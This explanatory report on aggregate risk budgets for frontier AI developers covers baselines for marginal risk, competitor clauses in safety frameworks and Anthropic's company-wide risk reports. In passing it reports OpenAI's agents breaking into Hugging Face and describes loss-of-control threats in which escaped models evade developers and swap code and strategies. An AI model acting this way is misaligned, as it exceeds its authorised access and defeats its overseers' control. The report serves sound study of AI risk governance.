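# Aggregate risk budgets for frontier AI developers

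## What it means to add up the risk of a developer's models

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A developer may have some models on sale to the public, others that only its staff use, and others still in training, all at the same time. Before releasing a new model, it usually assesses how dangerous that model is. It could also assess the total risk from all its models and activities, set a limit on that total, and cut back before reaching it. This limit is called an aggregate risk budget. Judging whether a company could run one requires a few concepts from safety engineering and a little probability theory.

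### Likelihood, severity and the meaning of "catastrophic"

Safety engineers describe a risk by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. A percentage alone, such as "a 1% risk", is therefore incomplete. A definite statement of risk also gives the severity and the time period, such as "a 1% chance, within a year, of an event that kills more than 1,000 people".

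Developers have no standard numerical definition of catastrophe, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' policies concentrate on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The usual causes they consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Definitions can differ even within one company, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for EU law, states that the company's other safety policy may define catastrophic risk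 differently.

Anyone who wants to add up the risk of a developer's models first has to decide how severe an event must be to count. A sum of probabilities treats every event above that threshold alike, whether it kills two thousand people or two billion, so a developer that cares about the difference needs a separate total for the worst outcomes.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

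A safety framework is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk. It describes how the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, what protections it will add, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer strengthened its safeguards.

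OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until the risk is sufficiently minimised. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

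Most developers set thresholds for capability because they can test it, for example by asking a model biology questions or by comparing novices who have its help with novices who do not. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers can draw on historical failure rates, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the existing numbers often come from consulting experts. There is also no agreement on how much risk is acceptable, as METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison.

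After the capability test, many frameworks also include a judgement on whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. But developers make that judgement one model at a time and mostly in words. A company with five models above a threshold, each with the required safeguards, complies for every model but doesn't record anywhere that five sets of safeguards can now fail instead of one. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar gap in assessments of a single system, where frameworks tend to judge biological, cyber and other risks separately and often have no rule for combining them.

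### Marginal, absolute and aggregate risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total level. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines a developer might choose: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk generally a sensible measure, and easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for an absolute figure, but a comparison can be informative even when both absolute figures are uncertain.

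The measured increase in risk depends on the baseline, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether those should include the company's own. If the company's own systems are included, the calculation leaves out the risk the company has already added. The paper recommends stating increases in absolute terms, which for probabilities means percentage points, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

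Aggregate risk is the combined risk of all the models and activities being counted, whether those of one developer or of the whole industry. A developer may hold its total steady for a year while the industry's total rises because competitors have expanded or new companies have entered the industry.

Marginal risk can also be small when aggregate risk is enormous. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, which attacks the use of marginal risk in AI policy, gave an admittedly oversimplified example. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe enough to avert disaster. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third could truthfully report a marginal risk of under 3 percentage points.

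The same thing can happen inside one company, through a series of releases. Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.5 percentage points, measured against the world as it stands on the day of release. It releases ten models, and each adds 0.3 points. All ten pass, but together they raise the yearly chance by 3 points, six times the limit for a single release. The increases add up even if the models are not independent of one another, because each increase is measured from where the last one ended.

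If the developer had kept measuring from the original starting point, the second release would have failed, at 0.6 points. The result therefore depends on whether a company uses a pre-AI baseline (a world without modern AI) or a post-AI baseline (a world that already contains the riskiest models available). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* develops this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual rise in risk "risk creep", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope towards accepting increasingly dangerous models.

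A developer can also satisfy a per-release rule without reducing the total risk it adds. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can keep the same pace of progress but divide it into smaller releases. In the invented example, a model that would add 0.9 points fails, but three successive versions that add 0.3 points each pass and add the same total.

### Adding the risks of separate models

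Often a developer will have a separate estimate for each model and will want the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has twenty models and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so within a year. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a failure in one model makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given model gets through the year safely is 0.999. The chance that all twenty do is 0.999 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 98.02%. What is left over is the developer's total:

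1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 1.98%

This is about 2%. For models with different risks p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Plain addition gives 2.00%, which is nearly the same, because it double-counts only years with two catastrophes, and those would be very rare. Addition becomes inaccurate when the risks are large. For twenty models at 10% each, it gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 88%.

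Without independence the formula fails too, but the total still has limits:

largest single risk ≤ total ≤ sum of all the risks

The developer's total risk is at least as large as the risk from its most dangerous model, because any catastrophe that model causes counts toward the total. It is at most the sum of the models' risks, because the sum counts every possible catastrophe at least once and any overlap more than once. For the twenty models, the total therefore lies between 0.1%, if all twenty would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and 2%, if no two could ever fail in the same year.

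The risks from one company's models are unlikely to be independent. A footnote to *marginal risk is bs* argues that different developers all use similar technology, so if the danger comes from not knowing whether that technology is safe, the outcomes will tend to be the same for all of them. The argument is stronger for one company's models, which share training methods, safeguards and staff. Insurers have the same concern, which they call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, lists several possible shared causes, including poisoned training data, "universal jailbreaks" (inputs that defeat the safeguards of many models) and flaws in software protocols that nearly every agent uses.

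A shared cause can greatly change the total. Suppose all twenty models rely on the same safeguard, which has a 1 in 500 chance of failing. The models are dangerous only if it fails, in which case each separately has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each model's risk is still 0.1%, but the total is only about 0.2%, a tenth of the figure for independent models.

The expected number of catastrophes is 0.02 a year in both cases, because expected numbers add up whether or not the risks are independent. The independent models would nearly always fail one at a time, whereas the models with the shared safeguard would fail about ten at once. A developer that reports only the chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore look safer if it put all its models behind a single safeguard.

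The sum of the individual risks therefore seems a sensible cautious figure for a developer that cannot measure how the risks depend on each other. The sum is cautious only if the list of risks is complete. Williams and colleagues note that people could use two models with slightly different strengths together in more harmful ways than either model alone would allow. An assessor who studies each model in isolation will leave that danger out of both estimates, and the true total can then exceed the sum, so the list needs a separate entry for joint uses.

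Different kinds of harm are also hard to add together. Established risk management has methods for combining them, such as weighted sums, or a rule that accepts a higher risk in one place if the organisation achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to frontier AI, where some risks are much easier to quantify than others and where it is unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the overall risk unacceptable. Counting only catastrophes above a single level of severity avoids part of this difficulty, but the estimates would still be uneven in quality.

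### A budget for a period, a ceiling at a moment

All of these sums assume a period of time. A hazard, which is a rate of danger per month or per year, accounts for time directly. Hazards add up over time, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the danger of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, converts a cumulative hazard H to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%.

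A risk ceiling limits the level of risk at any one moment, while a risk budget is a fixed amount of risk for a whole period, and each activity uses up some of it. Under a ceiling of 0.01 a month, another invented figure, a developer could stay exactly at the ceiling for five years without breaking it, yet accumulate a hazard of 0.6 and a 45% chance of catastrophe. Running at 0.02 a month for six months would break that ceiling from the first day, but a yearly budget of 0.12 would allow it, provided that the developer then kept its hazard at zero for the rest of the year.

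A budget limits the chance of catastrophe over a whole period, as seen from the start of that period. A company that has used up its budget after eleven months must therefore stop, even if no catastrophe has occurred and the present danger is no greater than before. One objection is that the risk from those eleven months has passed and should no longer count. But if the company stopped counting its past risk every month, only a ceiling on current risk would remain. Both budgets and ceilings also need a trigger level somewhat below the limit, at which the company begins reducing risk, because reductions take time.

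*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also separates two sources of hazard that use up a budget differently. State hazard comes from models already in operation. It is greater for more capable models and accumulates for as long as they are in use. Step hazard arises each time a developer trains a more capable model, because the new model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not. A larger gain in capability brings more of this hazard, whether the developer makes the gain quickly or slowly. A developer that slows down spreads the same steps over more months, which helps it stay under a monthly ceiling or a yearly budget. The total step hazard stays the same unless the developer uses the extra time to make the steps safer.

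### What belongs in a developer's total

A developer's total risk must count at least the models it has released, the models it uses only internally, its training runs, and any model weights that outsiders hold.

Released models are the most visible part of the total, and the risk from each can change. It depends on the model's safeguards and on what people connect the model to, and for some harms it grows with the number of users. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can lower the risk by restricting access or withdrawing the model.

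A rule about releases does not cover models while they are used only internally. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public launches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A running total of risk could use the same stages, as long as it did not count the same risk twice when a model moved between them.

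Training runs belong in the total because a model can do harm before anyone decides to use it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. It now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This precaution reduces the risk that a training run adds to the total, but OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on such containment alone.

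A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware. A developer cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. It also cannot rely on its safeguards surviving, because attackers can often recover abilities that developers have tried to remove, for instance by training the model further. For weights that are still secret, the developer's total risk should include the chance of theft multiplied by the risk that theft would add. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain measures to protect weights.

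After a model's weights are published or stolen, their risk still counts toward the developer's total, and the developer can make room only by reducing risk elsewhere. Suppose published weights took up 0.8 points of a 1-point ceiling. All the company's other models and training runs would then have to fit into the remaining 0.2.

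## The 2025 warning that small increases in risk add up

A developer that judges each model by the risk it adds must choose what to compare the model with. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen examined this choice in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), a paper for a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They warned that each new model could look safe compared with the models already on the market while the combined risk from AI development became unacceptably high.

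### Two baselines and three recommendations

The same test result can produce very different figures depending on whether it is compared with a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 30% can with the best model on the market, and 33% can with a developer's new model. The new model adds 28 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and 3 points over the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will not learn that AI has raised the share of novices who can do the task to more than six times what it was.

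The post-AI figure also depends on what other companies do. If a rival had released a model the week before that brought novices to 33%, the developer could have reported no increase for the same product. Because the baseline consists of the most dangerous models available, one careless release can raise it for everyone, however well other developers protect their models.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes some of the differences. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before counting any safeguards, but its policy allowed it to consider competitors when deciding which safeguards to require. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including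 open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond publicly available research or existing tools, a category that might or might not include other companies' models. If all three companies announced that a new model added little risk, each would mean something different.

Alaga and Chen recommended that developers make clear whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. A company could follow the advice on baselines by adding a sentence to each of its reports. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk is much harder, because the company has to know the total risk, know what level is unacceptable, and have a way to reduce it.

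The paper's abstract contains no figure for "unacceptably high", no trigger level for starting reductions, no method for adding up risks and no list of possible reductions. The warning concerns the cumulative risk of AI development as a whole, but the advice is for individual developers, who each control only part of that risk. Even if one company shut down entirely, the industry's total risk could still be above any sensible limit. Developers would have to coordinate their reductions, or each would need its own share of the total risk allowed.

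### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

By the time the paper appeared, several developers had already written a form of post-AI baseline into their policies. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Most of this language dated from October 2024 to April 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), legislators use the frameworks as a point of reference, so the language matters outside the companies too.

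Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, broadened the exception, which stayed in place through version 2.2 of May 2025. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The Frontier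 Model Forum adds that Anthropic committed to keeping more conservative safeguards than the other developer. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026.

The exception also covered a competitor that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards because of a model that did not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned in 2024 that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it believes the others will.

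OpenAI had no competitor clause until the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause applies when another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not install comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, under these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred.
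- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, presented the clause as a way of responding to shifts in the industry. Critics objected at once (Fortune, 2025). The clause's conditions are nevertheless stricter than those in the other policies of that year, and a company that met them all would at least leave a public record. Their weak point is the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI does not quantify. OpenAI also does not limit how many adjustments it may make, so it could relax its safeguards several times and judge each change too small to matter.

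Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, also considers competitors when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have deployed. The framework does not explain whether a high baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient, and it does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this factor publicly. The more important gap for an aggregate budget is that the list of factors leaves out the risk from OpenAI's own existing models.

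OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most new deployments would need few additional ones. Reusing safeguards is efficient, but it makes the risks of its models less independent.

The April 2025 clause appears to have stayed in force well into 2026. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The rewrite announced in August was apparently not ready by 1 September, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework, in a post that linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had written in the April 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level first. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October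 to 9 November.

Google DeepMind moved slightly in the other direction. In its February 2025 framework, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 (September 2025), which METR listed as current later that year, but kept the view that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept the option of lower security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This argument is more persuasive for security than for most other safeguards, because security mainly protects a model's weights from theft, and a thief who can easily get an equivalent model elsewhere gains little from stealing this one.

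Meta's framework of February 2025 included the comparison with competitors in its definition of danger, so it needed no separate clause. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Taken literally, this definition fails when two models could enable the same scenario. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could take a terrorist group all the way to a working weapon. The group could succeed with either model, so neither uniquely enables the attack and neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and the company may well interpret it more sensibly.

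The policies can also affect one another. Meta says it weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. If this leads Meta to release a model with lighter safeguards, other companies that include Meta's models in their baselines could cite the release as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

### What a developer would have to establish

Anthropic and OpenAI both justified their clauses by arguing that, in the situations they described, relaxing safeguards would hardly change the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, a company could know this only after establishing that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how a company would establish any of these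 things.

Companies find it difficult to judge how capable even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards while it was still determining whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. To judge a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on technical reports and press releases, which can be incomplete, use tests that are not comparable, or exaggerate the model's performance. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which helps.

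A competitor clause also reverses the effect of caution. Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4, assumed that the model might be dangerous, and added protection. If a company is unsure about a competitor's model and assumes the same, it has a reason to remove protection from its own model. Overestimating the danger, which would have been harmless in the company's own safety testing, now increases the risk.

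Judging a competitor's safeguards is no easier. Companies keep some of them confidential for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't see everything that was done before release just by using the finished product. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. According to Williams and colleagues, developers appear to lack rigorous methods for measuring how effective even their own safeguards are. These difficulties make it easy to underestimate a competitor's safeguards, and Williams and colleagues suspect that bias and commercial pressure would make developers more likely to do so.

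The claim about total risk depends on what counts as a "meaningful" or "small" increase, which the companies have not defined. It also depends on the kind of harm.

### When another unsafe model adds to the total

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if one is already available, a second equally capable model might make little difference. But Williams and colleagues list several conditions that must be met for this to be true, and they doubt that any of them is.

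People who want to cause harm may not know about the competitor's unsafe model, since information about a model's dangerous abilities is not always public. They might use a famous model instead of the most dangerous one. If the famous model's developer has just relaxed its safeguards, the attackers succeed where they would previously have failed.

They would also need to be able to switch to the competitor's model fairly easily. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy, but not always, particularly when users move from a polished commercial service to an open model they have to set up and run themselves.

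Finally, the two models together would have to be no more useful to an attacker than one alone, which the authors consider unlikely.

The same reasoning does not apply to accidents, even in principle. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to harm, regardless of what happens to the first company's users. These accidents may not be severe enough for a catastrophic risk budget to cover, but the risk of an accident that could kill thousands of people would add to the total in the same way.

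Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, is the clearest case of risks that add up. A terrorist chooses between models, so one unsafe model can replace another. Loss of control involves no such choice, so each unsafe model adds a separate chance of it happening. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double the probability. The increase would be smaller if both models shared the same flaw.

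The total could also be more than double. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might interact by amplifying each other's harmful behaviour or exchanging code and strategies. If they can, the danger from the second model depends partly on whether the first has already escaped.

A developer therefore has to judge separately for each risk whether competitors have made its safeguards pointless. The same model could add almost nothing to the danger of bioterrorism but a full extra share to the danger of losing control. OpenAI's clause partly reflects this, since it permits adjustments only in the capability area concerned. But some safeguards serve several purposes. A company that relaxes its monitoring because a competitor protects poorly against misuse may also become slower to notice a model acting on its own.

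### How standards erode

Williams and colleagues argue that even if companies made all these assessments perfectly, safety standards could still erode in either of two ways. In the gradual one, which they call the "boiling frog", several companies each relax their standards slightly. Each change looks reasonable by itself, but total risk rises without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about "risk creep" describes the same process, and it carries some weight because the Forum's members include all six companies with competitor provisions.

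Risk accumulates faster when more companies release models. If six developers each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the total rises by 2.4 points in a year, although no company has added more than 0.4. A developer that carefully tracked the risk from its own models would record only the 0.4 and could easily stay within its limit. Somebody would have to add up the risk across the industry to see the full increase, and Williams and colleagues consider the gradual rise especially plausible where no regulator or other body does so.

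Standards can also collapse suddenly in a "race to the bottom". When companies measure themselves against their competitors, the least responsible developer sets the standard for all of them. If one company abandons its safeguards, the others quickly lower theirs to avoid a commercial disadvantage.

OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the other developer to prevent this. The promise helps because if two companies both make it, neither can deliberately undercut the other. But a company only has to be more protective than the worst developer. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60% and still keep its promise, provided it met the other conditions.

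Mistaken estimates could also restart the race between companies that both mean to keep their word. Suppose two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, but each sees only part of what the other does and underestimates the other's rate by 10 points. The first believes its rival blocks 85% and relaxes to 86%. The rival estimates the first developer's new rate at 76% and relaxes to 77%. The first then estimates the rival's rate at 67% and relaxes to 68%. After these three moves, both have given up much of their protection, and each believes it is the more careful company. The requirement to share information would interrupt this sequence only if both developers disclosed enough for the other to correct its estimate.

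### The case for comparing at the margin

Despite Alaga and Chen's warning, developers still have reason to measure marginal risk, because often nothing better is available. *MARIA* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing AI systems when nobody knows the correct answers to test them against, concludes that absolute risk thresholds are appealing in theory but rarely workable in practice. It recommends comparing a new system with the one it would replace. European transport regulators have a similar principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

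GAMAB compares a system with the state of the art, though, so its standard tends to become stricter as technology improves, whereas a competitor clause can lower the standard because it compares a model with the least careful company. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may seem to add fairly little risk if several already do. Unlike frontier AI developers, those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

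The argument from ease of measurement also has limits. A developer can run its own tests to compare a new model with its previous one, or with people who have only a search engine. To compare itself with a competitor, it needs information that the competitor may be keeping secret. *MARIA* distinguishes information that is hard to obtain from information that organisations could collect or disclose but choose not to. Information about competitors' safeguards belongs at least partly to the second group. However, anyone can download and test open-weights models, so Microsoft's comparison with such models is easier to carry out than OpenAI's comparison with a rival's private safeguards.

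Measuring marginal risk is also fairer to a model that adds little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model has minimal net added risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Treating the model as the source of those capabilities would discourage useful releases without protecting anyone. The framework also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm might follow, because people can retrain an open model to weaken its protections. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weights model released in 2025, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if users could get past the safeguards. The framework therefore proposes that further changes to a model should trigger a new evaluation of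 its marginal risk.

A fixed baseline has problems of its own. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the world becomes more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that always compares with 2023 would include those changes in its figures. Measurement also gets harder every year, because testing what people could do without modern AI requires people and tools that it has not already influenced. The Forum is more concerned that a company that holds to a 2023 standard while others do not could fall behind commercially, and might be unable to sustain the policy without industry-wide or international rules.

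The company's restraint might then achieve very little, which is the most serious argument for competitor clauses. OpenAI says a rival's unsafe release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Expensive protections that leave the world no safer are hard to justify. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitively reasonable, but they add that strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and protect its reputation after an incident. Relaxing them could damage public trust and increase legal liability, especially if the company had already acknowledged the danger by installing them.

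Their legal analogy is a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped cause.

### Testing the argument with three developers

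The earlier example, with its 80% chance that each developer builds an AI able to kill everyone and its 10% chance that the first such AI is safe, can show how far the argument from restraint goes. With *n* independent developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and disaster follows in 90% of those cases:

chance of disaster = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
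|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer is right that leaving would change little, but each of the three can say the same by treating the other two as the baseline. If they all report their marginal risk this way, their reports total 8.64 percentage points. The actual chance of disaster is 89.28%, so more than 80 points go unreported. All three could comply with a rule that capped each developer's marginal risk at 3 points.

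The rule gives an even odder result when the danger is smaller. If each developer's chance of building the system drops from 80% to 5% and everything else stays the same, the chance of disaster is 8.8% with two developers and 12.8% with three. The third developer adds about 4.1 points, which breaks the 3-point rule. It therefore fails when the total chance of disaster is 12.8% but passes when it is 89.28%, because in the more dangerous case the other developers would probably cause the disaster without it.

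These figures assume that the developers succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on similar technology that works either for all of them or for none, the chance of disaster is 72% whether there is one developer or ten. Each of three developers could then report a marginal risk of zero. The example also leaves out competition, which might lead each developer to take more risks as others join.

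The same model can support a better argument for taking part: a careful developer might build the system first. Suppose the third developer has a 90% chance of making its system safe, while the other two still have 10%. Its entry lowers the chance of disaster from 86.4% to about 62.8%, because the careful developer is first in a third of the cases where somebody builds the system. That benefit depends entirely on the developer staying careful. If it used its competitors as a reason to cut its safety work to their level, the chance of disaster would rise to 89.28%, which is higher than if it had never entered.

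## Anthropic's reports on the risk of the whole company

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's promise to keep the risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic regularly assesses the risk from all its models and activities. An aggregate risk budget would need the same breadth, but the reports rate each category of risk separately, in words, and Anthropic does not add the categories up.

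### Why Anthropic dropped its earlier promise

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of the policy not to train or deploy, without the matching safeguards, a model that had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old aim as reducing the absolute risk of the company's models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. The exception for careless competitors in versions 2.0 to 2.2 had already weakened that aim.

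Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, which no single company controls. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

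Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

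Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the old policy would have required for much more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead it drew up one list of what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and another of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list unilaterally.

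Anthropic expects to meet both lists for AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The lists differ much more for AI that could automate research; the industry list calls for a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's list contains security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and better testing of safeguards, with no guarantee of how safe the result would be.

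The collective action argument concerns whether one company should pause while others continue. A company could accept it and still publish the total risk of its own models, or cap that total at a level that lets it keep competing. Every developer can also make the same argument, just as each of the three developers in the earlier example could say that leaving would change little.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

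An appendix to the policy names two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment if necessary. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

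- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

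Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs about the same, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most. For example, if Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models and one rival has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The promises also wouldn't apply to a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make weapons, since it wouldn't count as highly capable.

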